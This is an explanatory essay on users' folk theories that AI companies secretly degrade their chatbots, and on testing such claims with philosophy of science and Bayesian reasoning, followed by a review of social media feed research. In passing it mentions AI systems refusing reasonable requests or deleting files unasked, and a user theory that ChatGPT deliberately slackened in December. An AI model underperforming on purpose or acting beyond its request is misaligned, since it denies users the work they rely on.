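# Unfalsifiable Folk Theories of AI Misbehavior in User Communities

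## Why users build their own explanations of AI failures

People who use AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini explain the systems' failures to one another in forums, on social media and in public bug trackers, usually without knowing what, if anything, the company that runs the system has changed. Researchers call these explanations folk theories. The most familiar one about AI is that companies secretly weaken their models after release. Users call this nerfing, a video game term for making a weapon or character less powerful. Some folk theories turn out to be right, but others are unfalsifiable, which means that people hold them in a way that lets no obtainable evidence count against them.

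In *Perceived Drop in GPT-5 Quality Over the Last Few Weeks*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user complained that GPT-5 had begun to reason for less time, ignore instructions and repeat itself, which was a serious problem in long documents. One person replied that OpenAI might be adjusting its models in real time to balance server load, and doubted that users would ever find out. Another reply attributed the decline to shorter reasoning, meant to reduce that load, but added that this might be speculation.

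Participants disagreed in *Gemini 3.0 is a major downgrade*, a thread on Google's developer forum. One poster concluded that Google would keep lowering the quality of its models until even the least attentive customers noticed. Another asked for the test prompts to try them. Someone else wondered whether the difference could come from the thinking level, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before answering. Companies sometimes say instead that nothing has changed. *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not*, an article in The Decoder, reports that Anthropic gave this answer when many people agreed with a Reddit user who had cancelled a subscription and claimed that Claude "absolutely got dumbed down recently".

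A run of bad answers might come from cost-cutting, a setting, or bad luck, but users can see only the answers. They still have to do something, and what they do depends on the cause they suspect. They complain or leave if they suspect cost-cutting, and check the settings menu if they suspect a setting.

Misbehavior here means anything an AI system does that its users did not want, such as giving worse answers than before, refusing reasonable requests, fabricating facts, forgetting instructions, or taking actions nobody asked for, like deleting a file. The word does not imply that the system intended it.

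### What makes an explanation a folk theory

The psychologist Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, defines folk theories as intuitive, informal explanations, often partial and unspoken, that people use to make sense of a technology and decide how to act toward it. Researchers and policymakers hold folk theories too, sometimes alongside a sound technical account, because "folk" describes the manner of explanation rather than the person's expertise. Several folk theories began as careful analogies. "Stochastic parrots", for instance, was shorthand for a broad critique of large language models. In Lin's view, it became a folk theory when people separated the phrase from that critique and used it as a complete description of the models.

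The forum post *The Technical Collapse of ChatGPT* is a folk theory written in the style of an engineering report. The poster wrote that OpenAI had replaced the full GPT-4o model with distilled ones (smaller models trained on a larger model's outputs) and was reusing stored answers for similar prompts. The poster inferred this because the answers had become shallow and nearly identical across sessions. Those symptoms fit the theory, but new hidden instructions that favored short replies could also make answers shallow, and a model can give nearly identical replies to similar prompts without any stored answers.

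Technical vocabulary can hide a mistake. The blogger Rajbhar wrote that companies save money by adjusting a model's "Mixture of Experts" router to send users' queries to smaller, cheaper sub-models. But a mixture-of-experts router works inside a single model, where it picks which parts of the network process each token (a word or piece of a word). Sending a whole query to a cheaper model requires separate software. Companies do have such software, so they could be saving money this way, but not through the mechanism Rajbhar described.

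Expertise affects how people interpret a strange answer. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) cites a finding by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro that chatbot users with a computer-science background or long practice treated a nonsensical reply as an error and carried on, while novices took it for an autonomous act by the model and found it uncanny. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of how people respond to manipulative behavior by chatbots, participants' explanations of the behavior influenced whether they held the model, its designers or themselves responsible.

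People do not always drop these theories when the evidence contradicts them. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) describes long-term users of language models whose mental models let them tolerate contradictory evidence that would otherwise make them reconsider how reliable the tool is. These users keep a favorable belief about the tool, so the habit is not limited to people who complain.

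A folk theory can also be true. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, remarked that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded, but reported a case where the decline was real. For 56.5 hours between August 25 and 28, 2025, some requests to Claude Opus 4.1 got worse answers, including malformed responses and trouble using tools. Anthropic traced the fault to an update of the software that runs the model, and reversed the update. Users who had noticed a decline were right, though by Anthropic's account any who blamed deliberate weakening were wrong about the cause.

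### The layers between a user and a model

The August 2025 fault did not change the model itself. A service like Claude or ChatGPT has several layers, and a change in any of them can alter the answers.

The innermost layer is the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. They stay fixed while the model is in use, so a model does not wear out, and conversations with users do not make it better or worse unless the company trains it further. The company can also replace the weights on its servers. Willison notes that Anthropic has said it does not do this to a released model without changing the version number. OpenAI used to offer developers fixed versions of GPT-4 but kept each for only a few months, according to *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* The essay also distinguishes capability from behavior, because further training can drastically change how a model responds to some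 tasks without removing its ability to do them. Such changes may still cause problems for developers whose programs relied on the old responses.

To save money, companies rework the hardware and software that serve a model's weights to millions of people, and they are open about it. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes optimizations at every major layer of its systems, including inference, the process of running a model to generate output. Such changes can lower costs without affecting the quality of answers, but they can also introduce faults, as Anthropic's update did.

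Quantization, which means storing a model's numbers at lower precision, saves money but can directly reduce quality. *Quantization matters* (Willison, 2024) reports that Paul Gauthier ran versions of the open model Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct through a code-editing test. The original scored 71.4%, while a quantized version scored 53.4%. The quantized version took up 20 gigabytes, compared with 66 for a full-precision download. This is one model on one test, and people download such versions knowingly. The result makes the suspicion that companies secretly quantize released models plausible, but it is not evidence that any company does so.

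Routing sends a request to one of several models or servers without the user choosing. In September 2026 a paying ChatGPT customer wrote, in *ChatGPT Is Breaking Across Multiple Systems*, that GPT-5.6 Sol had suddenly begun to behave like a quick fallback model, whereas complex requests used to take visibly longer. OpenAI's support staff confirmed an outage and said it was over, but the problems continued, and the customer concluded that a browser or network fault could not fully explain them. Some users try to identify the model that answered them. *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, recommends a web page that does this by collecting supposedly random numbers from the model, because each model tends to favor certain numbers.

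Providers also give the model standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's message. These can set the tone, state the date or forbid a subject. Users usually cannot see them, and a provider can change them without changing the model. The aiscroll page *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, whose reliability is uncertain, reports that Anthropic withdrew an instruction about verbosity in April 2026.

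The harness, the software that manages a model's instructions, memory and tools, can have a very large effect on performance. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a puzzle experiment in which the company changed two harness settings but not the model. One setting kept the model's earlier reasoning available. The other, compaction, condensed old material so that it took up less of the limited text a model can process at once. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high and produced a sixth as much output. A company that accidentally made the opposite change would make its product much weaker without changing the model's weights.

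Finally, reasoning effort is the setting for how much a model works through a problem before answering. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium. According to Neela in *Has Your AI Model Gotten Stupider?*, the company said it did this because the model sometimes worked for so long at high effort that the screen appeared frozen.

It is technically possible for any of these layers to change without notice, and how much a user can keep fixed depends on how they access the model. A developer who calls it through the API can often request a dated version, write the system prompt, choose the reasoning effort and run their own harness, but the company still controls serving, quantization and routing. Someone using ChatGPT controls almost none of these layers and may not know that most of them exist.

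### Why answers vary when nothing has changed

A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one, so the same request can produce different answers. Lin therefore distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the samples a user happens to see.

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. Each candidate token has a score z, and the software makes its probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. If there are only two candidates, with scores of 2 and 1, the software picks the first about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 88% of the time at 0.5. At zero it always picks the token with the highest score. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next one, so one different word near the beginning can lead to a different answer, or to a program that fails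 where the last one worked.

The same prompt can produce different answers even at temperature zero. Servers process many people's requests together, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which the hardware adds up long lists of numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order can give a slightly different sum. When two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one the model picks.

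Because so many people use these systems, chance alone will give many of them a run of failures. Suppose a model succeeds at a type of task four times out of five, and a million people each give it three such tasks in one day. If the failures are independent, about 8,000 of those people will see three in a row. To those who had good results the day before, the model will seem to have changed, even though it hasn't. If even a small fraction of them post about it, a forum fills up with sincere reports that agree with one another.

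Random variation cannot explain everything, though. In *Developer Documents Azure LLM Performance Degradation Over Six Months*, the developer sgt3v repeated identical conversations with the same model at temperature zero on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The developer reported that the model's answers in JSON, a format for structured data, got progressively worse over that period. Chance would scatter the results around a steady level, so a real decline would point to a change in one of the layers, although it would not show which one or why the company made it.

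### The theories that recur

Five explanations come up again and again.

- The company secretly weakens the model to save computing power. In Rajbhar's version, it waits until the excitement has brought in subscriptions and then swaps in something cheaper.
- The company weakens an old model before it releases a new one, either to free up computers or to make the new one look better. In April 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), users speculated that Anthropic had scaled Claude back to control costs or to move scarce computing power to Mythos, a newer model.
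- The company singles out certain accounts or groups. 快科技 reported, on the strength of forum comments, that GPT-6 Astra had declined most for Chinese-language users and that many of them were getting low-end models.
- The model is lazy at certain times of year. In December 2023 some ChatGPT users proposed that it had learned from its training text that people do less work in December, and that it slackened when its system prompt gave a December date.
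- The "real" model is still there, suppressed behind filters. Users of the companion app Character.AI called it "lobotomized" after the company added guardrails and made other changes, as 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* relates.

The theory about filters is partly right, since many services do run separate safety filters on a model's inputs or outputs, and a company can switch those off. But Lin counts the idea of a removable filter on a neutral core among the six misconceptions, because the training that makes a model helpful and cautious changes the same weights that hold its knowledge and skills. A model with its outer filters switched off would still have the effects of that training.

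The theory that companies secretly weaken their models is harder to test because it gives a motive but doesn't specify a method. A believer who learns that the weights have not changed can blame quantization, then routing, then the system prompt. None of these explanations is unreasonable on its own, since companies do change all of these layers and users can rarely check. But a believer who keeps switching explanations can hold on to the theory whatever the tests show.

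## When no observation can refute an explanation

Suppose a volunteer gives a chatbot the same 200 programming tasks every week for three months, and the scores stay level. Someone who believes that the company secretly weakens the model can reply that the company doesn't weaken it during benchmarks, that it weakens only some accounts, or that of course it denies everything. Any of these could be true. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1930s about when defending a theory in this way becomes a fault.

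### Popper's criterion and its limits

Karl Popper proposed that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. Einstein's general relativity predicted how far the sun bends starlight, and astronomers measuring the bending during the 1919 eclipse could have found a different figure. By contrast, Popper thought psychoanalysts could fit any behavior into their theory. As Boudry (2011) explains in *Here be Dragons*, a thesis on pseudoscience, Popper saw the willingness to take bold empirical risks as the mark of a scientific attitude.

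The claim that "the model solves fewer of these 200 tasks in October than it did in September" is falsifiable, because anyone with the tasks could show it to be false if it were. No such test could refute "the company adjusts the model whenever that suits it," since that claim is consistent with the model performing well or badly in any given week.

Passing Popper's test doesn't make a claim credible, though. For example, the prediction that ChatGPT will answer only in Latin next Tuesday is falsifiable. John Norton, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, argues in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* that falsifiability is too easy to achieve and lends undeserved credit to bad proposals. He prefers to ask how strongly the evidence supports a claim, which is a matter of degree. According to *A contextualist solution to the demarcation problem*, most philosophers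 now think that any single criterion is too rigid to separate science from everything else.

The physicist Pierre Duhem and later the philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out that nobody tests a claim on its own. A theory T yields a prediction O only together with other assumptions, A₁ to Aₙ, about the instruments and the circumstances. If O fails to appear, then T or at least one of the assumptions is false, but we can't tell which from logic alone.

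The volunteer's test relies on a similar bundle of assumptions: that programming tasks would reveal the weakening, that the volunteer's account gets the same treatment as other people's, and that 200 tasks are enough. The last assumption is doubtful. If each task has an 80% chance of success, two weekly scores will differ by four percentage points or more about a third of the time by chance, so a real fall of three points could easily go unnoticed. Declines of that size do happen. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic's April 2026 postmortem, says that several weeks of internal testing found nothing wrong with a new instruction to keep answers short, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop.

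When a prediction fails, it is sometimes right to keep the theory and reject another assumption behind the prediction. When Uranus did not follow the path Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and proposed an unseen planet. They worked out where it had to be, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also departed from its predicted path, some astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it.

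The philosopher Imre Lakatos used this difference to repair Popper's idea. He argued that every research program has a hard core of claims and a "protective belt" of assumptions that its supporters adjust when results disappoint them. It is normal to add some assumptions that explain away unwelcome evidence, and Lakatos judged them by whether they also predict something new that people can look for. He called a program "degenerating" if its additions only explain away failures. He gave no rule for when to abandon such a program, and Boudry concedes that there is often no clear point at which sensible amendments turn into excuses.

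### Four reasons a claim can escape refutation

People use the word "unfalsifiable" for four different situations, and the remedy is different in each.

Some claims are untestable in principle. If someone believes that the "real" Claude survives behind its training but leaves no trace in anything the system does, no observation could count for or against that belief, even for an engineer with access to every file. Few theories about AI failures are like this. If the theory is that a company changed its system, for example, there is usually a record somewhere that would show whether it did.

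Other claims are too vague to test. A user who says "it got dumber" has not specified at which tasks, since when, or compared with what. Boudry describes the same problem in horoscopes. A prediction that could be fulfilled in many ways will match something, and the reader then assumes the astrologer meant that all along. Similarly, a user who complains that a model has "lost its spark" can count either shorter or longer answers as confirmation. Users can make such claims testable by specifying beforehand what would count for or against them.

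A third group consists of precise claims that only the company can test, such as "since June 3 the company has served a quantized model to free users at busy hours". An engineer with access to the servers could probably settle that within hours, but a user cannot. Social media users have the same problem when they suspect shadowbanning, the hiding of their posts without notice, because only the platform has records of who was shown a post. Wording these theories better would not help, because users would still lack access to the data needed to test them.

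Finally, people may test a claim, only for its supporters to find a reason to discard every result. The problem is then in how the supporters hold the claim. Napolitano (2021), in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, defines a conspiracy theory as one whose believers will dismiss any evidence against it. Two people could then believe the same theory while only one of them holds it unfalsifiably. Other philosophers doubt that many believers are this closed to evidence, and an opponent's frustration in an argument is poor evidence that they are.

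"The company secretly weakens the model" can belong to any of the last three groups, depending on who defends it and how, and it can move between them. Cardiff University's *Conspiracy theories and their epistemology* argues that a theory can stop being irrefutable once new evidence supports it without any appeal to a cover-up. A leaked configuration file showing the June 3 change would be such evidence.

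### The usual replies, one at a time

Boudry's catalog of how believers deflect criticism, based on a paper he wrote with Johan Braeckman, draws on parapsychology, alternative medicine and religious cults, among other sources. He distinguishes immunizing strategies, which are arguments that defenders bring in from outside to protect a belief, from epistemic defense mechanisms, which are built into the belief itself. The word "secretly" is a defense mechanism because a believer in secret weakening already expects the evidence to be missing. In practice the distinction blurs, because an excuse that people repeat for long enough becomes part of the theory.

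When benchmark scores hold steady, users who believe a model was changed may reply that "they exempt the benchmarks." Parapsychologists have a similar reply. One of them, John Beloff, coined the term "decline effect" for the way psychics tend to lose their powers as researchers test them more. Boudry objects that such ideas predict exactly what one would observe if there were no powers. Likewise, if a company changed a model but exempted the benchmarks, the scores would look the same as if nobody had changed it.

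The suspicion isn't silly, however, because Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and run cleanly only during it. Researchers exposed the gap by measuring emissions on the road, and someone who believes the company exempts benchmarks can use a similar method. If the company spares only known benchmarks, then new tasks, worded like everyday requests and sent at intervals from ordinary accounts, should show a decline that the public benchmark doesn't. This is the kind of new prediction Lakatos wanted. If those tasks show no decline either, and the believer answers that the company must recognize them too, the explanation no longer predicts anything.

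A related reply is that no benchmark can capture what the model has lost. Boudry calls this changing the rules of play, and compares it to alternative therapists' claim that controlled trials are pointless because every patient is unique. Benchmarks do miss a lot, but the claimed loss can be tested without them, because a user who can feel the difference should be able to pick out the older answers from a shuffled, unlabeled mix of old and new ones.

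**"Only some accounts get the weak version."** Boudry repeats a story from the magician James Randi about a water diviner who excluded failures from his success rate because, he said, his powers weren't working at those moments. The diviner chose which results to count after seeing them. A believer in this theory does the same by deciding that anyone with steady scores must have an unaffected account.

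Yet uneven faults are common, and in April 2026 Anthropic described some. Three product changes had each affected a different part of its traffic on a different schedule, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Unlike the diviner, Anthropic specified where to look. One fault made Claude forgetful on two named models between March 26 and April 10, in sessions that had sat idle for more than an hour. Anyone with saved sessions could check whether the forgetfulness appeared there and not elsewhere. A believer who names the affected accounts before a test is also making a claim that the test could refute.

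When a company accused of "nerfing" a model admits to something smaller, users may change the accusation to fit. A user who first claimed that the company had swapped in a cheaper model to save money may then say that a badly worded system prompt was the sort of thing they had in mind. Boudry gives the example of the Jehovah's Witnesses, who explained after Christ failed to reappear in 1873–74 that he had returned invisibly. He also cites the philosopher Nicholas Shackel, who compares the tactic to a castle whose owner lives on the pleasant open land and runs to the stone tower when attacked. With nerfing, the tower is the claim that something changed, and the open land is the claim that the company is cheating its users. Evidence that something changed does little to support the claim of cheating.

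**"Of course they deny it."** In *Of Conspiracy Theories*, Keeley (1999) remarks that, to his knowledge, conspiracy theories are the only theories whose supporters treat contrary evidence as support. Supporters reason that the more evidence the authorities produce, the more they must want people to believe the official story. Boudry goes slightly further in *The warped epistemology of conspiracy theories* (2020), on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), arguing that such theories predict that evidence for them will be missing and that evidence against them will exist. Applied to nerfing, this reasoning makes a denial a sign of guilt, though probability theory limits how far it can go.

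### What a denial is worth

Suppose users accuse a company of secretly weakening its model, and the company denies it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the accusation is true after the denial equal the odds before it, multiplied by the chance that a guilty company would deny the charge and divided by the chance that an innocent one would. If both are equally likely to deny it, the denial should not change the odds. "They would say that anyway" is then a good reason to ignore the denial, but not to become more suspicious.

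Someone who does become more suspicious takes on a commitment they may not have noticed. Say that a user gives T a probability of 0.30 and expects a denial with probability 0.90. Before the company speaks, the user's belief must equal the average of the beliefs they would hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

0.30 = 0.90 × P(T | D) + 0.10 × P(T | no D)

If a denial would raise the belief to 0.32, the first term is 0.288. That leaves 0.012 for the second, so P(T | no D) = 0.012 / 0.10 = 0.12. A user who finds a denial slightly incriminating must therefore find the absence of one very reassuring. Anyone who would become more suspicious after either a denial or silence has made a mistake, because they should already have been more suspicious before the company said anything.

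The user's numbers imply that a guilty company would deny the charge 96% of the time and an innocent one about 87% of the time. That could be true, since an innocent company might not bother to answer a rumor. But "no denial" also covers a confession, which would push the belief close to 1. The numbers allow at most a 1.2% chance of a confession, and if the user puts it at 0.5%, silence has to lower their belief to about 0.07. Hardly anyone who says "that's what they would say" would let silence lower their belief that much.

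A denial can also count in the company's favor. Lying is risky if employees can leak, customers can sue and outsiders can take their own measurements, so a guilty company might prefer to say nothing. If the 0.30 and the 0.90 stay the same but a guilty company would deny the charge only 80% of the time, a denial lowers the belief slightly, to about 0.28.

The same arithmetic applies to assumptions that protect a theory. Suppose the user, still at 0.30, thinks that a company that weakens its model has an even chance of keeping it at full strength for benchmarks, and that an unchanged model would pass a benchmark check 95% of the time. If the model passes, the theory survives, but the user's belief should fall to about 0.18. Volunteers then test their own accounts and find nothing. The user replies that the company must have weakened the model on other accounts, and gives that an even chance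 too. Their belief should fall again, to about 0.11. The numbers are invented, but the direction doesn't depend on them. A theory that needs an uncertain assumption to survive a result should lose some support, even if it hasn't been refuted.

### Do people retreat to untestable claims?

Arithmetic can show how people ought to respond. *The Psychological Advantage of Unfalsifiability* (Friesen, Campbell and Kay, 2015) reports four experiments on how they actually respond when the subject is religion or politics. None involved AI or any other technology.

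Two studies changed how testable a belief seemed and measured how strongly people then held it. In one, 103 moderately to highly religious adults read an invented news story about science and God. Half read that science would never settle whether God exists, and the others read that it might one day do so. Campbell and Friesen report in their Scientific American article, *Why People "Fly from Facts"*, that the highly religious participants expressed stronger beliefs after the first version, while the moderately religious did not. In the other study, 179 Americans rated President Obama's performance in five areas, such as job creation. The researchers reminded about half of them that much of his record could be checked. The gap in ratings between his supporters and his opponents was about 40% smaller in that group. According to Friesen, the opponents softened their criticism, and the supporters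 toned down their praise to a lesser extent.

The remaining two experiments more closely resemble a forum theory facing contrary evidence, because the researchers threatened a belief and watched how people defended it. They gave 117 religious participants a passage about the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, which argued either that the discovery undermined religion or that the two were compatible. Participants then rated how important ten reasons for believing in God were to them. Seven were hard or impossible to test, such as the claim that a moral life would be impossible without God, and three appealed to evidence. Highly religious people who had read the threatening version gave the untestable reasons more weight. Science on Religion's *When being unfalsifiable is a good thing* reports no change for the testable reasons, while Patheos' *Why are unfalsifiable beliefs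 so attractive?* (2014) describes a smaller rise.

In the fourth experiment, 174 supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage read supposed findings about how children of same-sex parents fare. People on both sides were more likely to call the question a matter of moral opinion when the findings went against them, and more often said that their view rested on facts when the findings favored it.

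I would not lean on the Higgs result alone.

Friesen and his colleagues acknowledge, according to Patheos, that a religion's central beliefs may happen to be untestable, so threatened believers may hold on to them because they are central, not because they can't be tested. The marriage experiment is less open to this objection, because participants treated the same question as more or less factual depending on which findings they had read. But they read one short passage and answered immediately, and nobody checked later whether the shift lasted. The idea that beliefs gradually lose their testable parts is speculation by the researchers, according to the British Psychological Society's digest of the research.

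AI users may behave in the same way, but this is a guess. Faith and marriage involve values that no measurement can settle, whereas the claim that a model got worse is entirely factual. The closest equivalent would be a user who, shown scores that haven't changed, moves from "they made it worse" to "they shouldn't change it without telling us". The new complaint may be fair, but the scores are irrelevant to it, and it doesn't support the original claim.

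### When only the company holds the evidence

Keeley, whom people often cite against conspiracy theories, did not fault them for being unfalsifiable. He argued that falsifiability is a fair demand in natural science because nature doesn't try to mislead anyone. Investigating a real conspiracy is more like studying neutrinos that are not just hard to detect but take steps to avoid detection, so investigators should expect false trails. Richard Nixon obstructed the Watergate investigation, and investigators who insisted on falsifiability would have given up too soon.

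An AI company holds the logs, the weights and the settings, and it has a commercial reason to play down a decline in quality. Users who distrust its statements are not irrational, and the events of spring 2026 give them some support. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, but at first neither its staff's use nor its internal tests reproduced the problems. A user who took this as a refutation would have given up a correct belief. Willison (2026) concluded in April that the complaints were "grounded in real problems", although the models themselves were not to blame.

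A user who reasonably distrusts a company can give its denial no weight, so that the denial neither strengthens nor weakens their belief, but this distrust is no reason to discard all other evidence. Napolitano argues that someone who suspects a conspiracy may expect some planted evidence, but that this cannot justify resisting all contrary evidence. Doubting Anthropic's account of its own servers, for example, gives a user no grounds to doubt a stranger who ran the same prompts in March and April and published the answers.

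Keeley himself judges a theory by how much distrust it requires as time passes. His example is a theory about the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which held that a few agents of the federal firearms bureau had known of the plot and covered up their failure to stop it. The FBI investigated and reported no such thing, so believers had to add the FBI to the cover-up, and then the reporters who must have discovered the truth. Each addition made the theory harder to believe, and a person who keeps adding conspirators eventually has no trustworthy source left for anything.

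The theory that a company secretly weakened its model can grow in the same way. At first it involves only a few engineers and a cost target. If independent testers find nothing, believers can say that the testers are incompetent or paid by the company, and that the cloud providers hosting the model are keeping quiet too. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* (2020) adds that missing leaks count against a theory when people have looked for them and failed, and that ambitious plots are harder to keep secret. These points count for little against a single quiet cost-cutting change, which a handful of people could make without thinking of it as a secret, but for much more against the claim that every large AI company has weakened every model for years. That would require silence from thousands of employees and from competitors who would gain from exposing one another.

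Distrust can also justify precautions without justifying belief. *Subcategory Generalism about Conspiracy Theories* (Noordhof, 2025) separates practical reasons for watching out for malign conspiracies from the question of whether a given theory is a good one. A developer whose business depends on a model has good reason to save old answers and rerun the same prompts each week, even if they think it unlikely that the model is being secretly weakened.

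### The same standard for company statements

Anthropic wrote in its April 2026 postmortem that "we never intentionally degrade our models". Hardly anything a user could observe would contradict this. Users can't see intentions, and "degrade" is a judgment, since a company may regard a faster and slightly less capable product as an improvement. If "models" means only the weights, the claim also doesn't cover the system prompt, the harness and the reasoning effort, where all three faults in that postmortem arose.

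The same document describes a deliberate cut to Claude Code's default reasoning effort on March 4, made after Anthropic's own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at the new setting. A message in the product explained the change, and users could switch back. Anthropic later called it the wrong tradeoff. Whether the cut was an intentional degradation depends on how the term is defined, and a company that can choose the definition afterward is protected from refutation in the same way as a user who redefines "nerfing".

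Anthropic's earlier denials differ in how easily they could be shown to be false. In a notice that Willison (2025) quoted on September 9, 2025, the company said that it never intentionally degrades quality "as a result of demand or other factors". "Other factors" covers every possible motive, but outsiders still can't check the claim because they can't tell whether a drop in quality was intentional. Eight days later, Willison quoted a postmortem in which the company dropped "intentionally" and said it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". Users can at least test this claim. For a month, they can send identical prompts at three in the morning and three in the afternoon, and have someone grade the answers without knowing the hour. Consistently worse answers in the afternoon would count against the claim, although the company could still blame a bug.

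Companies also make protective assumptions. Anthropic said that the first complaints in March 2026 were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. That was probably true, but a company can explain away any number of complaints as "normal variation" unless it decides in advance how many would indicate a real problem. Internal tests that find nothing call for the same caution, because Anthropic's tests initially missed faults that its customers had noticed.

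The most testable claims in the April postmortem are the dates, the version numbers, the affected models and the statement that the API was not affected. Developers who had logged their API results through March and April could have disproved that last claim if it were false. But they could not have checked why the company made the changes, so users still depend on its word or on an insider who contradicts it.

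## Interviews and field studies of social media feeds

Researchers began to study folk theories of algorithms around 2015, starting with Facebook's News Feed. Facebook, Twitter, Instagram and TikTok use software to choose which posts each person sees and in what order. The companies change this software often and explain little about it, so users were arguing about hidden changes years before chatbot users were. These studies cover only social media, so some of their findings may not hold for chatbots.

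### Finding out that the feed has a filter

In *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]* (2015), Eslami, Rickman and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users around Champaign, Illinois. Twenty-five did not know that Facebook filtered their feed. They believed that it showed every post from every friend, and that if they missed one, they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

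Some friends never appeared in participants' feeds, and participants attributed this to the friends themselves. Seven assumed that these friends didn't post, a few thought they had left Facebook, and others had decided that a friend was keeping posts from them because the two weren't close. The friends had in fact been posting, as the researchers then showed with FeedVis, a program they had written that listed everything a participant's friends had recently posted next to what Facebook had shown.

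These participants blamed their friends for something a company did, whereas people who suspect nerfing may be blaming a company for bad luck. They could easily have refuted their theory by visiting the friend's page, but the theory gave them no reason to look. A few of the 15 participants who already knew about the filter had compared their feed with friends' pages. Years on Facebook and number of friends had no noticeable bearing on who knew, but active use did. Those who knew opened Facebook 27 times a day on average, against 7 for the others. All seven people who ran a Facebook page or group knew, because Facebook gave them figures on how many people each post reached.

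A survey by Rader and Gray, also from 2015, found much more awareness. They asked people whether their News Feed showed them every post their friends created. Bucher (2016), in *The algorithmic imaginary*, reports that 75% of the 464 respondents thought it did not and 8% thought it did. The question itself may have led respondents to suspect a filter. Eslami and colleagues instead asked about one imaginary friend's post and waited to see whether the participant mentioned a filter. People who know that a filter exists may also not understand how it works. In a Pew Research Center survey covered by Fortune (2018), 53% of adult American Facebook users said they did not understand well why some posts appeared in their feed and others didn't.

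FeedVis initially left 19 of the 40 participants dissatisfied or angry, especially when the missing posts came from close friends or family. The researchers then let participants re-sort their friends and posts by visibility. On average, they moved 43% of their friends to a different level but only 17% of the individual posts. By the end of the study, 21 had come to appreciate the filter because much of what it hid was trivial, such as birthday greetings between other people. Thirty participants answered a follow-up email two to six months later. Most said they had changed how they used Facebook, and 24 were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, though one had quit because she felt lied to.

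This suggests that disclosure does a company little lasting harm, though the study had no control group, and the ten people who didn't reply may have been less satisfied. FeedVis showed participants only which posts Facebook had hidden, so they still had to guess at the rule Facebook used.

### Ten theories, two of them useful

The researchers had asked participants to think aloud as they explored FeedVis. In *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016), Eslami's group sorted their guesses into ten folk theories, which Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious* lists with quotations. One theory was that Facebook shows you more posts from people you interact with, and another was that it promotes posts that already have many likes and comments. Others were that plain text reaches more people than photos or video, and that Facebook shows a random share of each friend's posts.

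Most of these theories make predictions that a user could check. The exception is what the researchers called the Eye of Providence theory, in which Facebook is "powerful, perceptive, and ultimately unknowable." Any feed fits that description. One participant who kept seeing friends' very liberal posts thought Facebook had worked out his politics. If the posts had been conservative, he could have concluded that it was testing him or trying to provoke him.

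When participants were asked how they would take control of their feeds, they drew on only the interaction theory and the theory that Facebook's own settings, such as the option to hide a type of post, determined what appeared. Eight of the 40 could think of nothing to try. The theory that Facebook is all-knowing may have helped people make sense of their feeds, but it offered no way to control them. The researchers set the goal of taking control, and that goal favored theories that included something to adjust, so the result doesn't show that people abandon untestable theories once they have a practical goal.

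A theory can also be useful but wrong. Quartz describes a 1986 study by Willett Kempton of how people think about home thermostats. Some people think of the thermostat as a valve that releases more heat the further it is turned. It is closer to a switch that turns the heating on and off to hold a set temperature. Yet in some cases the people with the valve theory used less energy. Similarly, when a Facebook user's habits seem to work, that is better evidence for the habits than for the theory behind them.

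Karizat and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 TikTok users in the United States who believed that the app suppressed posts connected with marginalized groups, including people of color, disabled people and LGBTQ people. The researchers called this belief the identity strainer theory. Some participants changed what they posted or acted together to resist the suppression they perceived. The belief resembles the claim that an AI company gives certain accounts a weaker model, and it needs a similar test. Researchers would have to compare the reach of similar posts by people from different groups, which they could not do by interviewing 15 users about their own feeds.

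### Where the theories come from

For *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018), DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25, mostly students, about Facebook, Instagram or Twitter. The interviewer wrote each factor a participant mentioned, such as likes or the time of posting, on a card. The participant then arranged the cards to show how they thought the platform chose who would see a post.

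Nearly all participants (89%) relied on what they had seen on the platform, and half combined this with what they had heard from friends or read in the media. Some reasoned carefully, such as an exchange student who saw that friends in the United States got no more prominence in the feed than friends back in Singapore, and so rejected the idea that Instagram favors people nearby. Others started with an assumed motive. One participant was sure that Instagram puts celebrities first because it makes money from them, and then added further rules to that belief. People who attribute a chatbot's weak answer to cost-cutting also start with a motive.

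Agreement between sources could be weaker evidence than it seemed. One participant had suspected since high school that likes and comments determined what appeared on Facebook. The participant became certain when a boyfriend later said the same, but he had read it in a Reddit post. If the poster had only guessed from watching a feed, then all three people believed the same thing without any of them having checked it.

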